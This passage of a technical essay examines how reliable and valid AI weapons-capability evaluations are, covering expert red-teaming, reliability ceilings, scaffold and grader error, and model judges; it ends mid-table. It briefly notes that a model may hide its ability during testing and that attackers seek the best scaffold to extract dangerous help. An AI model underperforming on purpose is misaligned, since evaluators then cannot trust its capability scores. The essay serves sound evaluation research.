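In 1994 the education researcher Pamela Moss questioned whether validity requires reliability. Her article, "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", compared standardised testing with the way a university department chooses a new colleague. The members of a search committee read the candidates' work, bring different expertise to it and argue until they reach a decision. They don't correlate their separate ratings, and when they disagree, they go back to the evidence instead of averaging their ratings. Moss argued that an interpretation of a single case can be sound if knowledgeable readers consider all the evidence in context and defend their reading in open debate.

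Her argument does not contradict the ceiling, which limits correlations across many systems and does not apply to a judgement about one system. She objects to demanding consistency statistics for every kind of evidence.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether validity requires reliability depends on what reliability means. If it means only particular statistics, such as KR-20 or the correlation between raters, Moss is right that valid conclusions do not always need it. Those statistics suit only some problems. But validity does require reliability in the sense of evidence credible enough for the conclusion being drawn. Mislevy published a four-page journal article under the same title in 2004.

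Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model, is a good test of the two positions. OpenAI's two pandemic specialists, who judged GPT-6.2 Astra weak at open-ended threat ideation, worked more like Moss's committee than like examiners with an answer key. Nobody can calculate a correlation from two people's ratings of one model, and Moss would not ask for one. The specialists may have noticed things that no rubric covers. However, Moss's alternative depends on people debating shared evidence. OpenAI withheld the specific findings for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot follow such a debate, and they have no reliability figure to use instead.

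Mislevy's reply requires more of the specialists, especially when they conclude that a model is weak. If an expert reports that a model answered a difficult question correctly, another specialist can check the transcript, and a verified success hardly needs a reliability coefficient. A finding of weakness is also a claim about conversations that never took place. The two specialists saw only what they could get out of the model in the time they had, so the finding's credibility depends on whether other experts, with other prompts and more hours, would have reached the same conclusion. The company could find out by repeating the measurement with a second, independent team. Most reassuring weapons-capability claims are findings of weakness, so Mislevy's condition is hard to avoid.

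### Rare outcomes

Even without any noise, a correlation can stay far below 1 if the outcome is rare.

Suppose that scores contain no error and follow a normal distribution across a very large group of systems, exactly 1% of which would enable a successful weapon. The best possible test gives those systems the highest scores. If the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, the covariance is the frequency of the outcome multiplied by the average score of the dangerous systems. The top 1% of a normal distribution has an average of about 2.67, so the covariance is 0.01 × 2.67 = 0.0267. The standard deviation of the outcome is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. Dividing the covariance by this standard deviation gives a correlation of only 0.27 for the best possible test.

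If the scores have a reliability of 0.64 and the outcome depends on the true scores, this shrinks by a factor of √0.64 = 0.8, to 0.21. The same calculation for other frequencies shows how much depends on rarity:

| Frequency of the outcome | Highest correlation without error | Highest correlation at reliability 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.09 |

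Tests for rare dangers can still be useful despite these figures. The error-free test in the example identifies every dangerous system, even though it appears from its squared correlation to explain only 7% of the variance. If the evaluator replaced the scores with pass or fail grades, split at exactly the right score, the correlation would rise from 0.27 to 1. This is an extreme case of the effect NCME describes, in which changing the scale alters the statistics.

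Noise causes more misclassification than the small drop in correlation from 0.27 to 0.21 suggests. With a reliability of 0.64, fewer than four in ten of the truly dangerous systems would still be among the top 1% of observed scores. Harmless systems with lucky scores would take the places of the rest. For a rare outcome, an evaluator learns more from counting missed systems and false alarms than from a correlation.

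### Chains of proxies

Evaluators often justify a test through an intermediate step. They might argue that benchmark scores indicate how much a system improves people's laboratory skill, and that laboratory skill indicates whether they could make a weapon. If the scores correlate at 0.6 with laboratory skill and laboratory skill correlates at 0.5 with the weapons outcome, the scores do not necessarily correlate at 0.30, the product of the two, with the outcome.

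This works only if laboratory skill screens off the scores from the outcome, meaning that once someone knows the laboratory skill, the score gives no further linear information about the outcome. Write X for the score, L for laboratory skill and W for the weapons outcome. The general rule is:

r(X,W) = r(X,L) × r(L,W) + q × √((1 − r(X,L)²) × (1 − r(L,W)²))

Here q is the partial correlation between score and outcome, which is the correlation that remains after removing what laboratory skill predicts about each of them. When q is zero, the correlation between score and outcome is the product of their correlations with laboratory skill. If those are 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30. But q can be anything from −1 to 1, so the actual correlation could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. Even a modest q of 0.3 raises it to 0.51.

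There are good reasons to expect q not to be zero. A system with a high score might also help people plan and organise, which would affect the outcome without improving anyone's laboratory skill. If the outcome reflected each system's safeguards, and the best-scoring systems had the strictest ones, q could be negative.

The rule also fails when the intermediate measurement contains error. Suppose that true laboratory skill does screen off the scores from the outcome, and that it correlates at 0.7 with both. The correlation between scores and outcome is then 0.49. If a trial measures laboratory skill with a reliability of 0.36, as in the earlier example with ten novices per system, both observed correlations fall to 0.42. Their product is 0.18, less than half the true correlation between scores and outcome.

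The correlations must also all come from the same population. Benchmark scores vary between AI systems, but studies of laboratory skill usually compare people, and an evaluator cannot use a correlation across people in a chain about systems. The chain makes sense only if L is a property of each system, such as the average success of the novices who used it.

Caban proposes a multiplication rule of this kind for evaluations of AI agents:

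V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, or how closely they match an ideal set for the construct. V₂ is the agreement between results with simulated users and results with real ones. V₃ is the agreement between the grader and an independent human reference. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% survives. Caban calls the model heuristic, not a proved theorem.

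The chain rule shows why the product is not a general limit. Caban assumes that failures at different stages are independent. For correlations, the total equals the product under the right kind of independence, but it can be higher otherwise. For example, correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 have a product of 0.56, but the total can be 0.99.

The quantities in Caban's formula are also not correlations between successive stages. V₁ comes from a distance between two distributions of tasks, V₂ is an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers match in their actual values), and V₃ is a coefficient of agreement between raters. No theorem connects the product of these three numbers to a validity coefficient. When an agreement coefficient does estimate reliability, classical test theory uses its square root. A reliability of 0.75 limits a correlation to 87% of what it would otherwise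 be, so multiplying by 0.75 exaggerates the loss.

In practice the formula is hard to fill in. Caban estimated the validity of the tasks in one benchmark at 0.62, because agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline-booking tasks. That pass rate reveals a serious flaw, but 0.62 does not measure the distance in the definition, and Caban describes such figures as derived estimates. V₃ does not exist for a benchmark that a fixed program grades, because there is no second rater who could disagree. Caban therefore gives no total for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper and warns against inventing one. Weapons evaluators could likewise list what might go wrong between a question set and an attack, and estimate the parts they can measure, without multiplying the estimates into a single figure.

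### What imperfect tests can still show

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* replies to people who see little point in tests that do not measure what matters. It sorts the evidence about biological risk into four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations of models on a computer, trials that measure uplift in real laboratories, and actual incidents and near-misses. SecureBio concedes that evaluations are often noisy and that the relationship between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It defends them mainly on cost. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a fraction of that to run on a new model, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. Researchers might manage one such trial a year, which is much too slow to cover every new model.

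The formula supports SecureBio's view that a weak test is better than none. A test with a reliability of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.6 has a correlation of 0.42 with the outcome. If scores and outcomes are both normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems is also the more dangerous one about 64% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but it is a poor basis for a decision about a single model. With a correlation of 0.88, the best in the earlier table, the figure would be 84%.

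SecureBio also argues that many good evaluations together can reveal even subtle differences between models. This is right for random error, which averaging across tests reduces just as averaging across runs does. For example, if four tests each have a reliability of 0.5, measure the same true scores and have independent errors, their average has a reliability of 0.8. Averaging does not remove any bias the tests share.

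A trial closer to the real outcome may predict it no better than a benchmark if the trial is less reliable. If a laboratory trial has a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.36, its results correlate at 0.54 with the outcome. A benchmark with a relevance of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.81 has the same correlation. SecureBio ranks trials above benchmarks only when researchers carry them out properly, and it regards small trials as hardly better than anecdotes. Of the uplift studies so far, it considers only Active Site's trial large enough.

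Even a good trial may fail to persuade the people it needs to persuade. In SecureBio's example, researchers demonstrate uplift for novices, but the official they present it to mostly worries about people with some training. Cronbach and Meehl described the same difficulty in psychology. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. A weapons-capability claim therefore has to specify whom the system would help, and with what, before anyone can judge the evidence for it.

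SecureBio suggests that evaluations may be most useful for ruling out a danger. If a model does badly on a test of knowledge that an attacker would need, it probably poses no corresponding risk. This inference treats the knowledge as necessary for harm, so it doesn't require a high correlation between scores and harm, but it does require an accurate score for that one model. In the earlier benchmark example, random error had a standard deviation of 6 points. A model with a true score of 80 would then score 70 or lower about 5% of the time on a single run, and less than 0.1% of the time on an average of four independent runs.

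Repeating the test does not help if the evaluator gives the model poor tools or prompts, or if the model hides its ability, because the true score is then too low as well. SecureBio therefore limits the argument to models that evaluators have tested properly, and points out that wrongly declaring a model safe is far worse than a false alarm.

To supply the missing relevance figure, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a system helps people in a laboratory. The idea comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can stand in for protection against a disease. A few good trials could establish the correlation, and researchers could then monitor systems through much cheaper evaluations. With so few trials, though, the correlation would be very uncertain. If researchers had trial results for five systems and found a correlation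 of 0.6 with a benchmark, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.97. SecureBio suggests collecting detailed records of how participants used the models, so that researchers can check whether a model that failed to help people avoid a common mistake in the laboratory also fails a benchmark question about it. This would give many comparisons from each trial instead of one.

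## Sources of random error in weapons-capability scores

An evaluator who wants to raise the ceiling on validity has to reduce the random error in the scores, and the best way to do that depends on where the error comes from. Even if a model's weights stay the same, its score can change with the choice of tasks, chance differences between runs, the prompt and software around the model, and the person or program grading the answers.

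### Tasks

Every test uses only some of the tasks it could have used. Suppose a model would solve 60% of all the laboratory-troubleshooting questions that experts might write. Its score on a random 20 of them would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so 50% and 70% would both be ordinary results. With 200 questions, the standard deviation would fall to about 3.5 points.

Some random error cancels when an evaluator compares models on the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every model's score and leaves their order mostly unchanged. Error from the interaction between models and tasks remains. If one model is better at interpreting data and another at planning experiments, a set with many data questions favours the first.

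Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show how quickly model rankings stabilise as the number of tasks grows. They took existing results from nine benchmarks for AI agents, drew tasks at random from each benchmark, ranked the models on those tasks and repeated this 500 times. With five tasks per benchmark, the rankings correlated on average at 0.79 with the ranking from all the tasks, and the same model came first in 64% of the draws. With 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.98 and the same model came first in 99% of the draws. The small samples and the full set shared the same runs, software and grading, so these figures show only the effect of drawing different tasks.

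### Runs

A language model usually writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from the likely candidates, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In a long agent task, a different choice near the start can change everything that follows. Evaluators can often reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but this setting is unavailable for some models. Gringras (2026) could not use it for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

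A single run is not enough to estimate the size of this error, because a model that fails its only attempt at a task may be unable to do it or may have failed by chance. Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs in their data, so they had to treat run-to-run variation, inconsistent grading and some interactions as one quantity. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

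Repeated runs can also be misleading if they return stored replies instead of new ones. Anand asked language models to grade the same answers three times. The service that delivered the requests had stored the first replies and initially returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the graders appear perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the problem only because the software had logged an identifier for each response.

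### Prompts and scaffolds

The evaluator has to choose how to word and format the questions. An agent task also needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and turns its output into actions.

Gringras tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models answered the questions both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold split each question into parts, sent them to the same model in separate calls and combined the replies. It lowered the overall safety score by 7.3 percentage points. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so in most of the separate calls the model was answering an open question.

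Question format can affect scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the scores typically differed by about 5 to 20 points. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because the two formats needed different graders.

Scaffolds also affect models differently. On the same sycophancy questions, the splitting scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. An evaluator who looked only at the experiment as a whole could conclude that scaffolds hardly matter, because the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. Opus 4.6 also helped build the evaluation software, and Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the study with software that a different model helped write.

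The scaffold's effect is part of the true score if every repetition of a test uses the same scaffold. But if the claim covers many possible scaffolds, the test has sampled only one of them, and any special advantage that scaffold gives a particular model is error.

### Graders

Software grades closed questions the same way every time, so it adds little random error, but a programming mistake can distort a whole set of scores. Gringras describes a program that searched long answers for a single letter and mistook the word "I" at the start of a sentence for the chosen option. Correcting the mistake reduced the gap between two scaffolds from 48 points to 15.

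Open-ended answers need a human expert or a language model to grade them. A grader who is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, but a preference for one model's writing style does change it. The choice of grader can also change a study's conclusions. If Gringras had detected refusals with a list of keywords instead of a language model, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

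The most relevant evidence for weapons evaluations comes from a study by the research organisation RAND, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 11 language models write instructions for common laboratory techniques that could be used to make stand-ins for biological threats. Because human experts are slow and expensive, they built an automated grader to score the instructions against rubrics. In preliminary checks, the grader performed on par with human experts. Persaud and colleagues want a more rigorous study of its accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. They also want improved rubrics, including in how these handle the order of steps.

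If a language-model grader agreed with experts as well as they agree with one another, grading many answers would be much cheaper, but the scores could still be unreliable because the grader would reproduce any disagreement among the experts. That disagreement is also a problem when experts rate plans written by people. A grader could also agree with experts on average while favouring one model, so evaluators should compare its marks with theirs separately for each model. The highest scorers in the RAND study were GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, now several generations old, and the grader might agree less closely with experts on answers from current models. Evaluators also have to choose a design for the grader, and RAND researchers have tested five, including one with a single rubric and one that breaks the criteria into parts.

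### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory combines all of these influences into a single error term, E. Generalisability theory, an extension that Lee Cronbach and three colleagues described in a 1972 book, splits the error by source. The evaluator first decides what to compare, such as models, and which conditions the conclusion should hold across, such as tasks and scaffolds, then estimates how much each contributes to the variance in scores.

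For ranking models, Hardy and colleagues use this coefficient:

ρ = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a))

The terms are:

- σ²_M is the variance between models in their average performance over all the tasks and scaffolds that the claim covers.
- σ²_IM is the variance that arises because different models do well on different tasks, and n_i is the number of tasks.
- σ²_MA is the variance that arises because different scaffolds suit different models, and n_a is the number of scaffolds.
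- σ²_e is the remaining variance in a single attempt, including chance differences between runs and inconsistent grading. Each model makes n_i × n_a attempts, one for every combination of task and scaffold.

The formula leaves out overall task difficulty and scaffold quality because they affect all models equally if every model faces the same tasks and scaffolds. The coefficient is a reliability, so its square root is the reliability ceiling.

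As an invented example, take a benchmark with σ²_M = 1, σ²_IM = 2, σ²_MA = 0.5 and σ²_e = 3.29. These variances are on the log-odds scale, where a model's performance is the logarithm of its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. On this scale, statisticians conventionally set the remaining variance of one pass-or-fail attempt at π²/3, or about 3.29. With 20 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is:

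ρ = 1 / (1 + 2/20 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/20) = 1 / 1.76 = 0.57

The evaluator can use the same formula to predict what a different design would achieve before paying for it:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
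| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 200 raises the reliability only from 0.57 to 0.66. Running the original 20 tasks with four scaffolds raises it to 0.79, with fewer than half as many attempts as 200 tasks require. More tasks cannot remove the scaffold error because every new task uses the same scaffold. If that scaffold happens to suit one model, the model keeps its advantage on every task, and averaging over tasks preserves it. This is why the formula does not divide σ²_MA by the number of tasks. With more scaffolds, lucky and unlucky matches between models and scaffolds begin to cancel.

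Repeating the runs helps even less. If all of σ²_e came from chance differences between runs, running each of the 20 tasks five times with one scaffold would raise the reliability from 0.57 to 0.61. Repetition would help more on a benchmark with less scaffold error and more variation between runs, so the evaluator has to estimate the variance components before deciding what to pay for.

Grader error follows the same algebra. If a single grader marks every answer and favours one model, adding questions cannot remove that model's advantage. Anand measured this effect with about 350,000 judgements by nine language models, which graded answers to general chat questions on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single grader and unlimited questions, reliability would level off between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the question set. The nine graders included a deliberately weak one and an old model. With only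 the six current graders, the limits rose to between 0.80 and 0.93.

How a grader works can matter more than how many graders there are. On one of the question sets, replacing a general rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. When graders instead chose the better of two answers, the limit for a single grader rose to 0.986. This introduced an order bias, however. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to run both orders. Such a comparison could support a claim that a new model is no more helpful to an attacker than its predecessor, but it could not show whether either model exceeds a fixed threshold.

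### Reliability of agent benchmarks and safety scores

Hardy and colleagues estimated these components with results from 22 agent benchmarks. Their main figures come from 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine of these benchmarks. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The tasks included web browsing, programming, customer service and scientific work. The other 13 benchmarks had only a few tasks each, so Hardy and colleagues used them only in a combined analysis.

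Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. The same scores therefore have ceilings on validity of at least 0.97 for claims about the systems and between 0.38 and 0.92 for claims about the models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for fixed systems | Reliability for models | Reliability for models with unlimited tasks |
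|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

The web-browsing benchmark has more than six times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard, but it is far worse at ranking models. Unlimited tasks would barely improve it. Across the nine benchmarks, the largest gain from unlimited tasks was 0.097, on the airline benchmark.

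The high figures for fixed systems treat differences between scaffolds as real differences. A benchmark can therefore score well by separating systems with good scaffolds from systems with poor ones, but it may not reliably separate two similar models in the same scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, which is how well the scores from two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree if the same models did the same tasks in both. It ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. At the low end, changing the scaffold could largely reorder the models. This measure can somewhat overstate reliability, because both scaffolds use the same tasks and so share any error from the choice of tasks. In the invented example with 20 tasks, it would be 0.62, compared with a reliability of 0.57.

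All of these estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the lowest inter-scaffold figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The coefficients are on the log-odds scale, so they only roughly describe how stable a ranking by percentage correct would be. Like any reliability coefficient, they would be lower for a group of more similar models.

An evaluator can also spread tasks across several benchmarks, because a model may happen to suit one benchmark and adding more tasks from it would not remove that advantage. Hardy and colleagues projected that, with the same total number of tasks, reliability for ranking models would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. They estimated that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running everything.

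Combining benchmarks did not work as well for the safety scores that Gringras collected. A composite across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (ways of running the models) had a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The point estimate implies a validity ceiling of 0.50, but the interval allows any ceiling from 0 to 0.94. Gringras concludes that a single composite safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected reliability is only 0.51.

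The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation used only five models, which is too few to estimate how much models differ. Gringras left out a sixth model because it had missing data. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, while restoring data that Gringras had excluded lowered it to zero. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks. The benchmarks measured different properties, and there is little reason to expect the least biased model to be the least sycophantic.

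Neither study measured weapons tasks, so their numbers do not apply to weapons evaluations. A composite of biology tests might be more reliable than the safety composite, because general capability tends to raise scores on all the biology tests. The two studies do show that a long test can be precise for one claim and unreliable for another. Weapons evaluators can use their own data to check whether this is true of their tests.

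### One product or any scaffold

The claim decides what counts as error. Suppose a company claims that its new model is less capable of helping with weapons work than several others when they all run in the scaffold of its own product. An advantage that this scaffold gives one model is then a real difference. In the invented example, the 0.5 for model–scaffold interaction moves from error to signal, and the reliability with 20 tasks becomes:

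ρ = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 2/20 + 3.29/20) = 1.5 / 1.76 = 0.85

The ceiling rises from 0.75 to 0.92 without any new data. Adding tasks now helps too, since 200 tasks would give a reliability of 0.98. Users phrase their requests differently, so even with a fixed scaffold, variation between prompts counts as error unless the claim is about one exact prompt.

If the company publishes the model's weights, an attacker can build a different scaffold. The same is largely true if the company sells API access. The claim then has to cover scaffolds that the evaluator did not test, so the relevant reliability is the original 0.57. The 0.85 figure is for the company's product and is the wrong one to report with a claim that the model is safe in anyone's hands.

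Many weapons claims are about whether a model passes a threshold, and these are subject to more error than rankings. A hard set of tasks or a poor scaffold can push every model below the threshold without changing their order. Suppose the variance in the invented example is 6 for task difficulty, 0.6 for scaffold quality and 1 for tasks that suit particular scaffolds, which is close to what Hardy and colleagues estimated across their nine benchmarks. With 20 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability of the score itself is 0.37, compared with 0.57 for the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of the score itself was near zero for several real benchmarks. If the threshold applies only to one fixed set of questions, their difficulty no longer counts as error, but passing is evidence only about those questions.

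Generalisability theory also treats a model's average score over scaffolds as its true score, but an attacker would look for the best scaffold. In the invented example, scaffolds of equal overall quality still suit a given model to different degrees. A model that succeeds half the time with a typical scaffold would typically succeed about 67% of the time with the best of four. Testing several scaffolds gives the evaluator a more reliable average, but the highest result matters more for a claim that no attacker could get dangerous help from the model.

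## Estimating reliability from a small, secret test

Hardy and colleagues used nearly 30,000 attempts to separate the sources of error in agent benchmarks. A weapons evaluator may have only a few dozen questions, which must stay secret, and scores for a handful of models. Psychologists have simpler ways to estimate reliability from so little data. Each compares scores obtained under partly different conditions and counts only the effects of those differences as error.

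To compare the methods, suppose models answer 40 biology questions and software marks each answer right or wrong. The average model gets half of them right. A model's true score here is the percentage it would get right if it answered every question the evaluator could have written, and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

If a model has a probability p of answering each question correctly, its score on 40 independent questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/40. Across these models, p(1 − p) averages 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.15² = 0.2275, so the average error variance is 0.2275/40, or 0.0057. The true scores have a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. The reliability is therefore:

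ρ = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0057) = 0.80

Validity can be at most 0.89, the square root of this reliability. With a real test, the evaluator does not know how much true scores vary, so they have to estimate the reliability from observed scores.

### Repeated runs and parallel forms

The most direct method is to run the test twice on the same models and correlate the two sets of scores. This method counts only chance differences between runs as error, because the questions, prompt, scaffold and grader stay the same. If the questions happen to suit one model, they suit it both times, so that luck raises the correlation. With temperature at zero, the two runs might agree almost perfectly even if the evaluator had chosen the questions badly.

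To count luck in the choice of questions as error, the evaluator can write a second set to the same specification and correlate scores on the two sets, which psychologists call parallel forms. This is expensive for a weapons test, since experts have to write twice as many questions and keep them all secret. If the second set covers slightly different skills, some real differences between models also count as error, and the reliability estimate is too low. The method still doesn't count any advantage that a model gets from the scaffold or the grader as error, unless the evaluator changes those too.

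One test can therefore have several reliabilities. In the 40-question example, suppose chance differences between runs cause 40% of the error variance, and the other 60% arises because each model consistently succeeds on some questions and fails on others. Suppose also that a fifth of the variance in true scores comes from how well the scaffold suits each model.

| Second measurement | What counts as error | Reliability | Ceiling |
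|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same scaffold | Runs | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| New questions, same scaffold | Runs and questions | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| New questions, new scaffold | Runs, questions and scaffolds | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The 0.92 from repeated runs applies only to these 40 questions, not to a claim that a model lacks biological capability in general.

### Split halves and the Spearman–Brown formula

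An evaluator with one set of questions and one run can still correlate scores on two halves of the test, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. This correlation estimates the reliability of a test half as long. Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that converts it into an estimate for the full test.

Suppose a test becomes k times as long, and the new questions are as good as the old ones. The variance of the true average score stays the same, but the error variance falls to Var(E)/k. Putting this into the definition of reliability and simplifying gives:

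ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In the example, the two 20-question halves would correlate at about 0.66. With k = 2, the formula gives 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.80, the reliability of all 40 questions.

The reliability estimate depends on how the evaluator splits the test, and there are about 69 billion ways to divide 40 questions into two equal halves. If several questions refer to the same experiment, one mistake about it will make a model get them all wrong. Spreading those questions across both halves makes the halves agree more than they would if the questions were independent, so the estimate is too high. Keeping them in the same half avoids this.

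Both halves also come from the same run. If a search tool fails for the whole run, it lowers a model's scores on both halves, and the failure looks like low ability. Repeated runs would reveal the failure.

### Alpha and KR-20

Cronbach's alpha removes the need to choose a split. It is the average of the estimates from all possible halves, if the evaluator uses a version of the split-half formula that allows the halves to have unequal variances. For a test with K questions, it is:

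α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the question variances / variance of the total score)

KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, is the same formula for right-or-wrong questions. If a share p of models answer a question correctly, its variance is p(1 − p). If the questions in the 40-question example are equally hard, each has a variance of 0.25, and these variances add up to 10. The total number of correct answers has a variance of 45.1. KR-20 is therefore 40/39 × (1 − 10/45.1) = 0.80, which matches the reliability calculated earlier.

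If errors on different questions are unrelated, alpha cannot exceed the reliability of the score on those questions, at least in a large population of models. The variance of the total score, Var(X), is the sum of the question variances plus C, the sum of all the covariances between questions. Unrelated errors add nothing to C, so C comes entirely from true scores, and alpha for K questions equals K/(K − 1) × C / Var(X).

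The variance of the total true score also includes each question's own true variance, which a single run cannot separate from error. But the variance of a difference is never negative, so the true variances of any two questions add up to at least twice their covariance. Adding this inequality over every pair of questions shows that the questions' true variances sum to at least C/(K − 1). The variance of the total true score is therefore at least C + C/(K − 1) = C × K/(K − 1). Dividing by Var(X) shows that the reliability is at least alpha.

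Alpha equals the reliability if the difference in true score between any two models is the same on every question. Otherwise alpha is too low. Suppose a test has one part on interpreting data and another on planning experiments. In each part, true scores have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between the parts is 0.5. The total true variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and the total observed variance is 4, so the reliability is 0.75. The observed variances of the two parts also add up to 3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.50.

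The ceiling calculated from alpha would be its square root, 0.71 here, but the real ceiling is 0.87, so a criterion could correlate with the scores at 0.80. A low alpha therefore does not disprove a claim about these particular scores. It is stronger evidence against a claim about biology questions in general, if the test questions are a random sample of those the evaluator could have asked. In that case, ability specific to one question counts as error, and alpha estimates the relevant reliability directly.

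Correlated errors can push alpha above the reliability. Suppose a faulty tool adds the same random error, with a variance of 0.5, to the scores on both parts of the test. The total observed variance rises to 6 and the reliability falls to 0.50, but alpha rises to 2 × (1 − 4/6) = 0.67. Alpha rises because it depends on how closely the two parts agree, and the shared error increases that agreement.

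### Why KR-20 cannot measure a model judge

Many weapons evaluations use a language model to grade open-ended answers. An evaluator might want to check such a judge with KR-20, since it requires neither a second run nor a human expert. Zhu's simulations showed that KR-20 depends strongly on the spread of the answers, and Zhu also tested KR-20 as a check on a real judge.

Zhu wrote short answers to science questions so that the correct marks were unambiguous, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them against ten-point checklists. Nearly 5% of the model's verdicts were wrong on the 180 answers with usable grades, but KR-20 was almost the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct marks that a perfect judge would have given (0.5231).

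The data cover many answers and checklist points but only one judge with one set of instructions, so they can't be used to isolate the judge's contribution. Isolated mistakes lower KR-20, but generous grading throughout an answer inflates its score and can raise KR-20. When Zhu scattered mistakes at random, at the same rates as the real judge's, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real mistakes clustered in particular questions and answers, which brought KR-20 back up to 0.522. The close match with a perfect judge's KR-20 was partly a coincidence, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.073 to 0.074.

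KR-20 also did not show the direction of the judge's mistakes. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In a test of weapons capability, a judge like this would make models look more capable than they are.

Zhu's error rates come from one model and simple answers, so they may not hold for judges of weapons tests. The problem with KR-20 does not depend on those rates. To assess a judge, an evaluator must either test it on answers whose correct marks are known or vary the wording of its instructions. Running the judge again with the same instructions shows only how much its output varies by chance.

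The dependability index from generalisability theory can also mislead evaluators who use a pass mark, because it runs from 0 to 1 and looks like the probability of a correct decision. With a pass mark of five points out of ten, Zhu's judge made the right decision on 92.8% of answers, but the index was 0.60. Even for error-free marks, the index was only 0.54, because it treats the choice of checklist points as a source of error.

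### The same 40 questions with frontier models

A reliability of 0.80 applies only to models that vary as much as those in the original example. Suppose the evaluator now uses the 40 questions to compare frontier models, which still average 50% but whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points. The variance in true scores falls to 0.05² = 0.0025. The error variance hardly changes, at (0.25 − 0.0025)/40 = 0.0062. The reliability becomes:

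ρ = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0062) = 0.29

The ceiling on validity falls from 0.89 to 0.54. The scores can now account for at most 29% of the variance in any outcome, even though the questions and grading are the same. Psychologists call this effect range restriction.

The Spearman–Brown formula also shows how long the test would have to be. Solving it for k, with a current reliability of 0.288 and a target of 0.80, gives:

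k = (0.80 × 0.712) / (0.288 × 0.20) = 9.9

The evaluator would need about 400 questions.

| Questions | Reliability, spread of 15 points | Reliability, spread of 5 points | Ceiling, spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
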